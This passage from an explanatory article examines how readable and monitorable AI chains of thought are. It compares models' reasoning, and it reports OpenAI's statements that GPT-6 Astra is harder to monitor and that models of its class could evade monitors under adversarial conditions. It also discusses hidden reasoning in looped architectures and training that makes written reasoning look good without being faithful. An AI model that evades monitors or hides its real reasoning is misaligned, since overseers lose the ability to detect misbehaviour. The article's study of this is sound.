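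The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. Adjusting for length barely changed this. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12. It wrote concisely and with little repetition, which suits a reader who can work out the missing steps.

But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, and R1 ranked third, so a model can have both high accuracy and helpful reasoning. The models also differ in many respects, so comparing them can't show how training one model to explain more would affect its accuracy.

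R1's good rank is compatible with Jose's findings, because R1's language is at its worst on hard questions, and Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved. Their test also rewards a chain of thought for containing useful steps, even if it contains much else. Kimi K2 and R1 helped weaker readers with long, repetitive texts, which took extra computation to write.

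### What developers report in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has made this a practical concern. In the model card, as quoted by The Stack, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chains of thought compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's definition of monitorability, which is how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. The decrease therefore doesn't mean that Astra writes gibberish, since a chain of thought in perfect English scores badly if it leaves that information out.

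OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It describes keeping chains of thought monitorable as a core research goal. These are a developer's claims about its own product, though the main finding is unfavourable to the company.

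A model may also write less because it does more of its reasoning without words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in a form that people can't read at all. Such reasoning would resemble the lists of numbers that Andreas and colleagues' agents exchanged, and a reward for plain English would have no text to score. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

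According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, Pachocki answered that OpenAI remains committed to chains of thought that people can understand. The company also said that its use of the technique in Astra was limited and that it had no plans to move entirely to hidden reasoning.

The main drawback of keeping large language models readable may be the extra computation. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study of the models from GPT-5 to Astra, which found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The researchers attribute this loss of transparency partly to the models' greater ability and partly to choices about architecture, training methods and computing costs. Earlier OpenAI work had found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier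 to monitor but needs more computation for the same result, and a company that answers millions of requests would need that extra computation for each one.

Jose warns that training a model to write legibly may also teach it to make its written reasoning look better in other ways, without changing the underlying reasoning. Rewarding readable text would then make the chain of thought easier to read but less faithful, and so less useful for monitoring than the original illegible text.
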